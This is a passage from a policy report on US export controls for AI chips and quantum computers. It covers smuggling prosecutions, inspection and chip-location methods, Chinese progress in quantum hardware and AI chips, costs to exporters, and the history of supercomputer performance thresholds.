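| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | Millions of dollars' worth of chips | Thailand |
| Earthmade Computer, California | October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore |

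The Super Micro case is by far the largest. Prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who is a fugitive; and Ting-Wei Sun, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allege that the men directed orders through a company that could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers then moved most of the servers to China. Prosecutors say servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The December charges added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national who allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed.

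The FBI alleges that Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, sold to the Chinese government. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. The smaller cases follow a similar pattern. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* covers the Florida group, and its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* covers three people who allegedly tried to buy from a California hardware company.

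Prosecutors usually act after the chips have shipped. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on chip tracking, notes that the alleged ALX shipments ran from October 2022 to July 2025, and that investigators reconstructed both California cases from shipping and payment records. By then the chips had been in use for months or years. A conviction punishes the seller and may deter others, but it doesn't recover the chips.

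Established companies face heavy fines because they have assets and a reputation to lose. Miller & Chevalier describe three recent settlements. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures for sales to a Chinese military university under another name. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, for sending chipmaking tools to China through South Korea without licences. Bosch paid about $36 million over German-made sensors and software for Huawei that fell under a foreign direct product rule. Its export-control team had missed the rule when BIS introduced it in 2020. Penalties like these can persuade companies to hire more compliance staff but have little effect on a shell company that exists for a few months.

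### Did better thresholds cause the smuggling?

A common argument is that BIS's October 2023 rewrite of the chip controls pushed Chinese companies from legal avoidance to smuggling. Until then, they could legally buy the H800, so they had little reason to break the law. The timing of the growth in smuggling is consistent with this argument. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2023 study *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described smuggling as limited but likely to grow. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling totaled 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

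The RTX 4090 gaming card is the clearest example of a new threshold making an ordinary trade illegal. It had no fast links to other chips, so the 2022 test didn't cover it, and dealers sold it openly in China. The 2023 test covered it because of its arithmetic speed. Some of the trade continued, and RTX 4090s are among the goods in the Earthmade case.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The alleged ALX shipments began in October 2022, and smuggling continued while the A800 and H800 were on legal sale. Legal avoidance also continued after 2023. Before the April 2025 licence requirement, Nvidia sold China H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's figures can't show how the H20 ban affected smuggling, because its model allowed for larger dealers during the ban. Epoch AI had press reports of such a dealer, but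 the estimated increase came partly from this assumption.

The performance gap between the best chip and the best legal one probably explains more of the demand for smuggled chips than the threshold's exact position does. In 2023 the H800 had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. The H20, the best legal chip in 2024, had far less TPP than the H100 and only 7 per cent of that of the B200, the smugglers' most popular product in 2025. Any threshold low enough to keep the B200 out of China would have created the same demand. Chinese buyers also needed far more computing power in 2025 than in 2022, whatever the rules.

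BIS's January 2026 policy partly tested this explanation. The H200 has 44 per cent of the B200's TPP, so licensed sales should have reduced demand for smuggled chips. Beijing then blocked most imports, so few companies had the legal alternative. The November 2026 limit on renting chips abroad should increase that demand, because it restricts a lawful substitute for smuggling.

### Inspections and staff

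BIS can visit a foreign buyer to check that the goods are there, but only with the host government's cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such visits as highly effective but expensive. They also point out that inspectors can't tell what is missing unless they know what should be there. Export filings record what a buyer has received over time, not what it still has. BIS requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres in a pre-approved programme, but not from buyers generally.

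Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working copies of servers, with genuine-looking labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors switch the equipment on, look for tampered stickers and check the identity of everyone present.

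Sampling would make inspections cheaper. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking a customer at short notice to return a few randomly chosen chips. If 37 per cent of a company's chips are gone, the share implied by Megaspeed's records, a request for five has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If 10 per cent are gone, it takes about 22 chips to reach the same probability. A customer could still claim that a chip had failed, and returning chips interrupts legitimate work.

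Nvidia and the server makers are liable for later owners' actions only if they know a buyer intends to divert the goods. Warning signs create a duty to ask, but Nvidia sells partly through distributors, who sell to many small resellers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer".

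BIS has few people for this work. It received $44 million more for enforcement in fiscal year 2026 and began hiring agents and overseas officers. For 2027 it requested $450 million, an increase of $215 million that would more than double the enforcement team. These figures imply a current budget of about $235 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even the larger budget would not be enough, so they favour methods that exporters or independent auditors can carry out.

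Foreign cooperation has limits too. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned a former executive, but Singapore found too little evidence to charge her, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not enforce American export controls but did not want companies to use it as a conduit. Its investigators are therefore looking for false declarations, which are offences under Singapore's own law, and its 2025 server case was also a fraud prosecution.

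### Checking chips at the factory

Instead of smuggling finished chips, a Chinese designer can order its own from a foreign factory through another company. In October 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a die made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. The order had come through another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, but an estimated two million or more dies had reached Huawei, far more than the number of chips in any of the smuggling cases.

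BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule, which created the presumption that chips made with advanced processes are controlled unless the factory shows otherwise. BIS also required factories to vet customers with a standard form and report on some of them, and it published lists of approved designers and packaging companies. The rule took effect at once, except for some duties, which began two weeks later. It remained in force when the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which had been issued a day before the foundry rule.

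The rule moves the burden of proof from BIS, which has few inspectors, to a small number of factories that have the design files. It also relies on the number of transistors, which the factory can count. Even a designer that misstates what a chip is for can't easily hide 50 billion transistors from the factory that makes it.

The November 2026 amendment, which made the presumption harder to overcome, is aimed at designers in places where AI chips need a licence. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that try to use advanced factories elsewhere. The same rule added Singapore and Malaysia to the places where a licence is needed, so setting up a small design company there should no longer be an easy way to order chips for a Chinese customer. But genuine start-ups in those countries now have fewer ways to prove they are legitimate.

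A similar rule would be of little use for quantum computers. Companies and laboratories often make their own processors, and an outside manufacturer can count the qubits in a design but cannot tell how often its gates will fail.

### Proving where a chip is

Several proposals would let an owner prove a chip's location remotely. The simplest measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 3 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

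A server in Singapore could check that a chip is in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, by timing its reply, which should take a few milliseconds at most. If the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the signal needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal faster, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate. To fake a quick reply, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a computer in Johor, which is much harder than printing a fake label.

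Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, cheap and unobtrusive, because recent chips can already sign messages. It works only for chips that are switched on and connected, so a chip in a warehouse or in transit gives no reply, and neither does a smuggled chip that its new owner keeps offline. The method can therefore show that a buyer no longer has its chips, but not where they went. This matters most to a buyer that wants to order more.

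On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It also promised to add three compliance and security officers. Nvidia had not said that the requirement would apply everywhere, and it is an imperfect judge of its own customers because it earns money from each sale. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible tracking and remote shutdown in the H20 chip, so wider use of the tool may give Beijing another reason to favour domestic chips.

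*5G CATS* proposes a related approach using 5G mobile networks. More ambitious designs would have the chip measure or limit its own computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty such mechanisms and cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari argues that export controls assume officials can detect diversion and verify how buyers use chips, but the rules provide no means of doing either. Simple location checks would help officials detect diversion within about a year, but would not help them verify how chips are used.

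### Quantum groups on the Entity List

The United States has acted against Chinese quantum research mainly by adding organisations to the Entity List. In November 2021 BIS listed the quantum communications company QuantumCTek, its Shanghai affiliate and a national laboratory in Hefei, citing possible uses in code-breaking and in countering stealth aircraft and submarines. In May 2024, four months before the quantum computer controls, it listed 22 more organisations over quantum technology, including Origin Quantum and the University of Science and Technology of China, whose team built Zuchongzhi 3.0. It added seven more in March 2025.

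The thresholds in 4A906 hardly matter for buyers on the Entity List, because an American company needs a licence to sell them almost anything under US export rules, whether a 20-qubit machine, a 200-qubit one or an ordinary oscilloscope. The list therefore covers the lasers and optics for neutral-atom computers, which the parts controls leave out. Exporters can also check a buyer's name more easily than a machine's error rate.

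The list has two gaps. It applies only to goods under US jurisdiction, so a German laser with little American content can still go to Hefei if German law allows it. A listed laboratory can also order through a middleman. The Chinese universities that C4ADS studied bought Nvidia chips through obscure suppliers, and the same method would work for laboratory equipment, which attracts much less attention.

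### Measuring a quantum computer

A customs officer can't tell by looking at a quantum computer whether it falls under 4A906. A trapped-ion or neutral-atom machine ships without qubits, because the operator loads the atoms after installation. The number of qubits it can hold depends on the lasers, the electronics and the software. A superconducting processor contains its qubits, but many chips also have couplers between them that look much the same under a microscope. Counting the control cables gives a rough qubit count, since each qubit usually needs its own.

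A customs officer can't measure a quantum computer's gate error at the border. A superconducting machine takes a day or more to cool, and any machine needs calibration before its gates work properly. So the officer has to rely on the maker's data sheet and published results, and on the paperwork.

Once a quantum computer is installed, its error rate is fairly easy to measure. Engineers run random sequences of gates that should return the qubits to their starting state and see how quickly the success rate falls as the sequences get longer. At an error rate of 0.001 per gate, about 37 per cent of 1,000-gate runs finish without an error, and at 0.0012 about 30 per cent do. A few thousand runs are enough to distinguish the two rates.

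A quantum computer's error rate is hard to verify because the owner controls the machine. The export control entry covers machines with low error rates, so an exporter near a limit benefits from a poor test result, and a technician can produce one by using old calibration settings. The buyer can later restore the accuracy. AI chips are easier to check because their maximum speed is fixed in the silicon. Public claims about quantum computers partly solve the problem, since a company that tells customers its gates fail once in 1,250 operations can't plausibly tell BIS that they fail once in 500.

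Officials can test the parts more reliably. To check a refrigerator, an engineer turns up a small heater inside until the temperature reaches 0.1 K, then reads the heater's power. A mass spectrometer can measure the silicon-29 in a sample. The limits for these items apply to physical properties, but someone still has to notice the shipment and have the right equipment.

### No known quantum prosecution

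There appears to be no public prosecution or BIS penalty over an item in the 2024 quantum entries. Miller & Chevalier's selection of enforcement actions from January 2025 to June 2026 includes none. The nearest case dates from December 2022, when US prosecutors charged members of a Russian procurement network over electronics and test equipment, some of which the prosecutors said had uses in quantum computing.

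The absence of quantum cases is weak evidence of compliance. The quantum controls have been in force for 27 months, while prosecutors in the ALX case brought charges 34 months after the first alleged shipment. If investigators find a quarter of all violations, as Epoch AI assumes for chips, they would find none of three violations 42 per cent of the time, and none of ten about 6 per cent of the time. The absence of cases therefore makes a large illegal trade unlikely, but a few refrigerators or amplifiers could have been exported illegally.

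Other explanations are at least as likely. Few machines exceed the limits, and a stolen one would be of little use without its maker's engineers. Chinese laboratories can also build their own machines or legally rent time on foreign ones. Officials may not be looking for violations involving parts, since BIS has focused its enforcement on semiconductors and high-performance computing.

### The Affiliates Rule

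The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, now suspended, extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half-owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. It did the same for companies owned by parties on BIS's list of military end users and by some people and companies under Treasury sanctions. Treasury had long applied a 50 per cent rule to its own sanctions.

The stakes of different listed companies are added together. The rule covers a laboratory supplier if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent, but not if they own 30 and 19 per cent. An exporter that knows a buyer has a listed owner must find out the size of the stake or get a licence. Finding out takes a lot of work, because ownership records in China are often incomplete and BIS doesn't publish a list of affiliates.

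The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the end of its suspension of expanded end-user controls for affiliates from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the two extra months. BIS also added no organisations to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, after adding 143 in 2025.

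The suspension matters less for AI chips than for quantum technology. Chips under 3A090 already need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, whether or not BIS has listed that parent. Most laboratory equipment is not subject to this rule. While the suspension lasts, an American supplier can therefore sell lasers and electronics that are not on the control list to a subsidiary of a listed quantum institute without a licence, provided BIS has not listed the subsidiary and the supplier does not know that the goods are for the institute itself.

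## What has happened to Chinese quantum computing and AI computing

Chinese laboratories have stayed close to Google in superconducting quantum computers, while Chinese AI chips have fallen further behind Nvidia's. The controls are only one possible cause of either result. Another is Beijing's industrial policy, which predates the controls. The government set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014 and made quantum computing a national project in 2016. A third is technical difficulty, since some things are hard to make in any country. Dates help separate these causes, because a control can't explain something that happened before anyone expected the control.

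### Chinese quantum computers beside American ones

The suppression factor in the table is the number by which a logical qubit's error rate is divided each time the surface code's distance rises by two, so a higher factor is better.

| Machine | Country | Reported | Qubits | Accuracy or performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | US | December 2024 | 105 | Two-qubit error 0.0033, suppression factor 2.14 |
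| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | China | December 2024 | 105 | Two-qubit error 0.0038 |
| Quantinuum Helios | US | November 2025 | 98 | Two-qubit error 0.0008 |
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 | China | December 2025 | 107 | Suppression factor 1.40 |
| IBM Nighthawk r2 | US | September 2026 | 120 | Programs of over 7,500 operations |

*Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Zuchongzhi 3.0 in which the team ran random programs on 83 of its qubits, with 32 layers of two-qubit gates, and collected the outputs. They estimated that the American supercomputer Frontier would need 6.4 billion years to do the same. The task has no practical use, and only about one run in 4,000 was free of errors. The team compared its result with Google's older Sycamore chip, but Google announced in the same month that its newer chip, Willow, had done a similar task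 that would take a supercomputer 10^25 years.

The American lead is larger in trapped ions. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-qubit error rate just over a fifth of Zuchongzhi 3.0's, on a machine that can perform a gate between any two of its qubits.

In error correction, the Hefei team was about a year behind Google. Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, describes the team's December 2025 result on Zuchongzhi 3.2 as the first outside the United States in which a larger surface code gave fewer errors. Zuchongzhi 3.2 has a lower suppression factor than Google's Willow, meaning its errors fall less as the code grows, so it would need more physical qubits to reach a very low error rate. Google's figures imply that a logical qubit failing once in a million rounds would take a code of distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits. If Zuchongzhi 3.2 had the same logical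 error rate as Willow at distance 7, it would need distance 51, or 5,201 physical qubits.

On 4 December 2026 the journal *Science* published the team's next result on the same chip. *我国学者在量子纠错领域取得关键突破* (周 and 汪, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes it as the first complete set of surface-code logical operations on superconducting hardware. The team prepared, measured, merged, split and moved logical qubits, and combined these steps into a family of gates that includes the C-NOT. It moved a logical state across the chip both by merging and splitting neighbouring patches of code and by stretching a patch and then shrinking it. The fidelity was between 0.84 and 0.91, so the operations are still much less reliable than the chip's physical gates.

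Sanders (2025), a physicist at the University of Calgary, wrote that the Hefei and Google experiments showed a close race despite the export restrictions. The race is close in superconducting machines, but that is weak evidence about the 2024 controls, because the first Zuchongzhi 3.0 paper appeared only about three months after the American rule took effect. The team must have built the machine with equipment it already had. In February 2024, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, all the refrigerators used for Zuchongzhi came from Finland.

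Any effect of the refrigeration controls should appear first in larger machines. Dotson (2026) reports in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations* that IBM's next chip will have 520 qubits and that IBM plans to link two of these chips in 2027. To match this, a Chinese team would need more cooling power and far more wiring than it needs for 107 qubits.

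Chinese investors are also funding machines that don't need the refrigerators. QBoson, a Beijing company that computes with light at room temperature, raised about $145 million in April 2026, according to *China's Quantum Supply Chain*, an essay on the specialist website PostQuantum. Its machines solve optimisation problems and can't run general quantum programs. A Hefei spin-out announced a programmable photonic computer in November 2025, but it has only four qubits. Chinese photonic research was already strong in 2020, so the controls may have attracted money to it but did not start it.

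### Refrigerators, amplifiers and control electronics

China had no maker of dilution refrigerators in 2021 and now has at least ten, by PostQuantum's count. They advertise cooling power close to that of the European models.

| Refrigerator | Maker | Cooling power at about 0.1 K (microwatts) |
|---|---|---|
| ez-Q Fridge | QuantumCTek (China) | 450 |
| SL1000 | Origin Quantum (China) | 1,000 |
| System with four dilution units | CASQI (China) | 2,000 |
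| Proteox | Oxford Instruments (UK) | over 850 |
| XLD1000sl | Bluefors (Finland) | over 1,000 |

The table makes the Chinese refrigerators look better than they are. PostQuantum found no published vibration data for any of them, and vibration disturbs qubits. Many makers quote the lowest temperature a refrigerator reaches when empty, rather than when it holds hundreds of cables and a working processor. The Chinese models have been in operation for two or three years, compared with a decade or more for European ones.

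This new industry began before BIS put refrigerators on the control list in September 2024, according to PostQuantum's own chronology. That weakens PostQuantum's claim that BIS deserves more credit for the industry than any Chinese plan. The parent of CSSC Pengli, a state-owned maker of hospital-scanner coolers, approved a project on refrigeration for quantum computing in 2018. Hefei Zhileng, which has a state-owned backer, was founded in May 2023, and QuantumCTek delivered its first refrigerators in mid-2023. Chinese planners had a warning, though, because BIS began reviewing quantum technology for possible controls in 2018 and put QuantumCTek on the Entity List in 2021.

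*Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 commentary by Elias Huber for the London defence institute RUSI, gives a more convincing account of the roles of state support and export controls. It argues that state support had already created the suppliers, but laboratories preferred established foreign brands until the restrictions forced them to buy Chinese equipment and help its makers improve it. Chen Jie, the founder of CSSC Pengli, told an interviewer in June 2023 that orders were flooding in after the United States put the company on the Entity List.

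Some Chinese products announced soon after new US export controls were already in development. Peng reports in *China replaces imported quantum computer component with domestic product* that Origin Quantum unveiled a Chinese-made microwave connector module days after BIS listed the company in May 2024. Such a part takes longer than that to develop, so the listing can explain the timing of the announcement but not the product itself.

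Chinese control electronics are further along. Origin's Tianji 4.0 system, launched in May 2025, can run more than 500 qubits, according to PostQuantum. The Berlin research institute MERICS was more cautious, writing in *China leverages AI to make quantum computers more usable* that the system could lay the basis for mass-producing 100-qubit machines. MERICS also judged that China was behind the United States in quantum computing overall.

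The remaining gaps are in less visible parts. PostQuantum knows of no Chinese company that makes pulse-tube coolers good enough for a dilution refrigerator, so the ten refrigerator makers depend on American and Japanese suppliers. It also found no Chinese company selling the most advanced parametric amplifiers, although researchers in Hefei make simpler ones for themselves. So although Origin says its Wukong computer is 80 per cent Chinese, the rest includes parts that the machine can't work without.

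Helium-3 is another weakness, but PostQuantum overstates it. The essay puts world production at under 200 litres a year and the amount one refrigerator needs at 25 to 100 litres. That would fill at most eight refrigerators a year, yet Hefei Zhileng alone claims capacity for 60, so production must be much higher. The gas comes mainly from American and Russian nuclear weapons programmes, and Russia has no reason to withhold it from China.

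Chinese researchers have published little about time or money lost. Huber mentions disruption to hardware and to the training of specialists but gives no figures. Public statements from China mostly claim the opposite. In MLex's *China highlights quantum-hardware breakthrough after export restrictions* (2026), a senior scientist says that China turned its bottlenecks into drivers of development. Scientists who depend on state funding have a reason to say this, so the lack of complaints is not good evidence that the controls did little harm.

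Chinese makers can also sell in countries where allied companies can't. MERICS reported that Origin was preparing to export its smaller SL400 refrigerator to South Africa, Russia and Iran. If those sales go ahead, the controls on China will have helped create a supplier for Russia and Iran, which the allies also restrict.

### Huawei's chips and China's share of computing power

Huawei's best AI chip was once nearly as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei announced the Ascend 910 in October 2018, before the United States put the company on the Entity List and four years before the first AI chip thresholds. The chip, made by TSMC, had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,096, or 82 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's 2020 A100, which had 4,992. In 2025 Huawei's Ascend 910C had a TPP of about 12,000, about a third of the 36,000 for Nvidia's B200.

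American and allied controls explain much of this gap, but 3A090 explains little of it. Huawei lost TSMC in 2020 because of the foreign direct product rule. Chinese factories can't make equivalent chips because the Netherlands has never let ASML sell them an EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. Part of the gap also exists because Nvidia and TSMC improved unusually fast in those years, leaving other chip designers behind as well.

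Estimates of Chinese AI chip output vary by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 230,000 H200s. Bloomberg reported 600,000 of them and 100,000 of a newer chip, equivalent to about 560,000 H200s. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (CNAS, 2026) averages the two forecasts to get 390,000. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) implies about 250,000. Even CNAS's figure represents only roughly a twentieth of the computing power in Nvidia's reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell chips in late 2025.

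Some of this output may depend on the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo, nearly three million by CNAS's count. If so, the output is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make once that stock runs out.

SemiAnalysis based its low forecast on a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, assuming that Huawei used all the stacks it could get. The BIS control on this memory is therefore probably one cause of low Chinese output, but not the only one. All three leading makers of the memory had sold their 2026 production, according to IFP, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand. Even without the control, Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for scarce stacks.

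Huawei announced in September 2025 that its 2026 chips would use its own high-bandwidth memory. The first, the Ascend 950PR, was to have a TPP of 8,000, a third less than the 910C. Huawei may have to accept slower chips for a while as it replaces foreign memory.

China's share of the world's AI computing power is uncertain. CNAS cites an Epoch AI study of large AI supercomputers in early 2025 that put 74.4 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 11.5 per cent in countries other than the United States and China, which leaves about 14 per cent for China. Epoch AI's later work on smuggling implies about 9 per cent at the end of 2025, since it puts smuggled chips at a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's. The two figures don't show a decline, because the first covers only the large clusters that researchers could identify. Both count chips by location, so they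 leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports also held the total down, so part of the 2026 shortage was the result of Chinese industrial policy.

### Chinese models and rented chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese AI models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The average gap is much smaller than would be expected from the difference in computing power. Chinese developers have made good use of limited hardware, as DeepSeek did with the H800. They have also used American chips and, according to US officials, American models.

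The dispute over Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows how hard it is to tell how much of China's AI progress depends on American technology. In July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. He also said that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a method called distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, K3 is weaker evidence of China's independence than its quality suggests.

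Moonshot kept looking for American chips. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that month that the company wanted them to train a significantly larger successor. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a contract for 32 servers, or 256 chips if each had the usual eight. Moonshot disputes the documents.

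After BIS issued its rule on remote computing, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This is the clearest case so far of the rule stopping a particular purchase. The $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year at the late-November market price of $7.19 an hour each, but the rule lets a data centre supply a Chinese customer with only 333 of the slightly older B200s without a licence.

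Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule does not require a total loss, because Moonshot can still rent smaller amounts from several operators. The forecast may also help Moonshot ask Beijing for more imported chips. But Moonshot had already cancelled a large contract, and the forecast is consistent with the size of the models it wants to train.

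The same article reports a delay at Z.AI, another Beijing developer, which had planned to release its three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 model in November. The BIS rule took effect on November 19, too late to explain most of the delay. One source partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, which are company measures, not export controls. The rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

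Prices also suggest that chips are scarce in China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. Some of the rise reflects a worldwide shortage, since IFP found that the hourly rent for an H200 rose by a quarter during 2025.

### Costs in the controlling countries

Exporters have lost far more from the chip controls than from the quantum ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Yet Nvidia could sell other customers almost everything its suppliers could make. When it stopped making H200s for China in early March 2026, it reportedly moved the capacity to newer chips for American buyers. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together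 have 1.7 times the total processing performance of those H200s. The controls cost Nvidia less than its lost market share suggests while factories are full, but they would cost it more if demand fell.

Data-centre operators in Asia had fewer ways to adjust. The Business Times reports that some were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones and that the hourly rental price of a B300 fell 7 per cent in the weeks around the November rule.

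The quantum market is much smaller than the AI chip market. PostQuantum estimates that the world spends $200 million to $320 million a year on dilution refrigerators, less than a seventh of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026. Losing Chinese sales can still seriously hurt a specialised firm. The Chinese refrigerator maker Liangyi increased its revenue by 177 per cent in 2024 to about $10 million, some of which might otherwise have gone to Bluefors or Oxford Instruments.

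The controls' effect on joint research is harder to measure. All nine institutions on the Zuchongzhi 3.0 paper are Chinese, but the controls are only one possible reason. When the United States and China renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies, and since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred most American investment in Chinese quantum computing. Huber argues that Britain would lose a useful view of Chinese work if it cut research ties.

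Trade in quantum equipment still runs in both directions. The Shanghai company Precilaser has sold nearly a hundred laser systems to Harvard, and according to US records cited by PostQuantum, no American company made an equivalent of the ones MIT bought. Some Chinese lasers cost a third as much as German or American ones, so a wider break in trade would raise costs in American laboratories. In October 2025 China announced controls on ytterbium and europium, which some quantum devices use, and suspended them within weeks. The ytterbium controls are a limited threat, because an ion-trap computer holds only a few hundred atoms and a gram would last for years.

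Chinese officials and companies warn that exclusion will hurt Europe too. Chu quotes Guo Guoping, a founder of Origin Quantum, as saying that Chinese equipment has advantages in performance and price. He has a commercial interest in selling this equipment, but the laser prices suggest that he is right about some components.

### Slowing China or speeding up substitution

CNAS argues that the controls slow China, and notes that Chinese AI companies name the chip shortage as their main bottleneck. PostQuantum argues that the controls speed up China's replacement of foreign technology, and cites a 2025 study in the *Chinese Political Science Review* that found US sanctions positively correlated with the growth of China's chip industry. That correlation would appear even if sanctions had no effect, because Washington tends to restrict the industries in which China is advancing fastest.

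Comparing quantum parts is a better test, since the same laboratories buy all of them.

| Part | New controls in 2024? | Chinese commercial supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution refrigerators | Yes | At least ten makers |
| Pulse-tube coolers | Yes | None good enough for dilution refrigerators |
| Advanced parametric amplifiers | Yes | None known |
| Lasers | No | Strong, with exports to American universities |

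China built a refrigerator industry under the threat of export controls and a laser industry without them. It has not replaced imported coolers or amplifiers, although allied governments restrict exports of both. On this evidence, export controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for China to replace imports. Related skills in Chinese industry and state funding matter more.

Four cases can't settle the question, but better measurements would help. Researchers could record the share of each part that Chinese laboratories have bought from domestic suppliers each year since 2018, and see whether it rises faster for controlled parts than for similar uncontrolled ones. They could also record which refrigerators the laboratories use for their best processors, which is more informative than the number of units makers claim to sell. For AI chips, the useful figures are the number of high-bandwidth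 memory stacks that Chinese factories produce, the TPP of Huawei's best chip relative to Nvidia's, and the share of leading Chinese models trained entirely on domestic hardware. Patent counts are a poor guide, since Chu cites a European Commission report in which China has 46 per cent of quantum patents but only 5 per cent of quantum companies.

The November 2026 rule creates a natural experiment because Moonshot depends on rented chips, while ByteDance and Tencent have received some H200s of their own. If Moonshot's releases slow down in 2027 and the other two companies' don't, the rule is a likely cause. If all three companies' releases slow down, the safeguards against distillation would be a better explanation, as long as the companies had relied on distillation to a similar extent.

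The two views can also both be right at different times. If the controls set China back two years now but leave it with an independent industry in ten years, supporters can reasonably argue that the two years matter more for AI, because models go out of date within months. The same tradeoff looks worse for quantum computing. Today's machines can't break encryption, so a delay now prevents little harm, and China might have its own supply chain by the time a dangerous machine is possible.

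## Whether a fixed technical threshold stays accurate

Both regimes now use more than one measure. The quantum entry, 4A906, combines the number of qubits with their gate error, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added density, memory bandwidth and sales volume to its measures for AI chips. Both regimes still depend on officials being able to describe a worrying machine in figures that will stay accurate for some years, an approach the United States had already tried with supercomputers.

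### The supercomputer limits

In the 1990s American officials rated computers with a formula called composite theoretical performance, which gave a result in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and the government essentially banned exports of high-performance computers to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. Performance limits applied to tiers 2 and 3. China, Russia, India and Israel were in tier 3, where exporters needed a licence for any machine above these limits:

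| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

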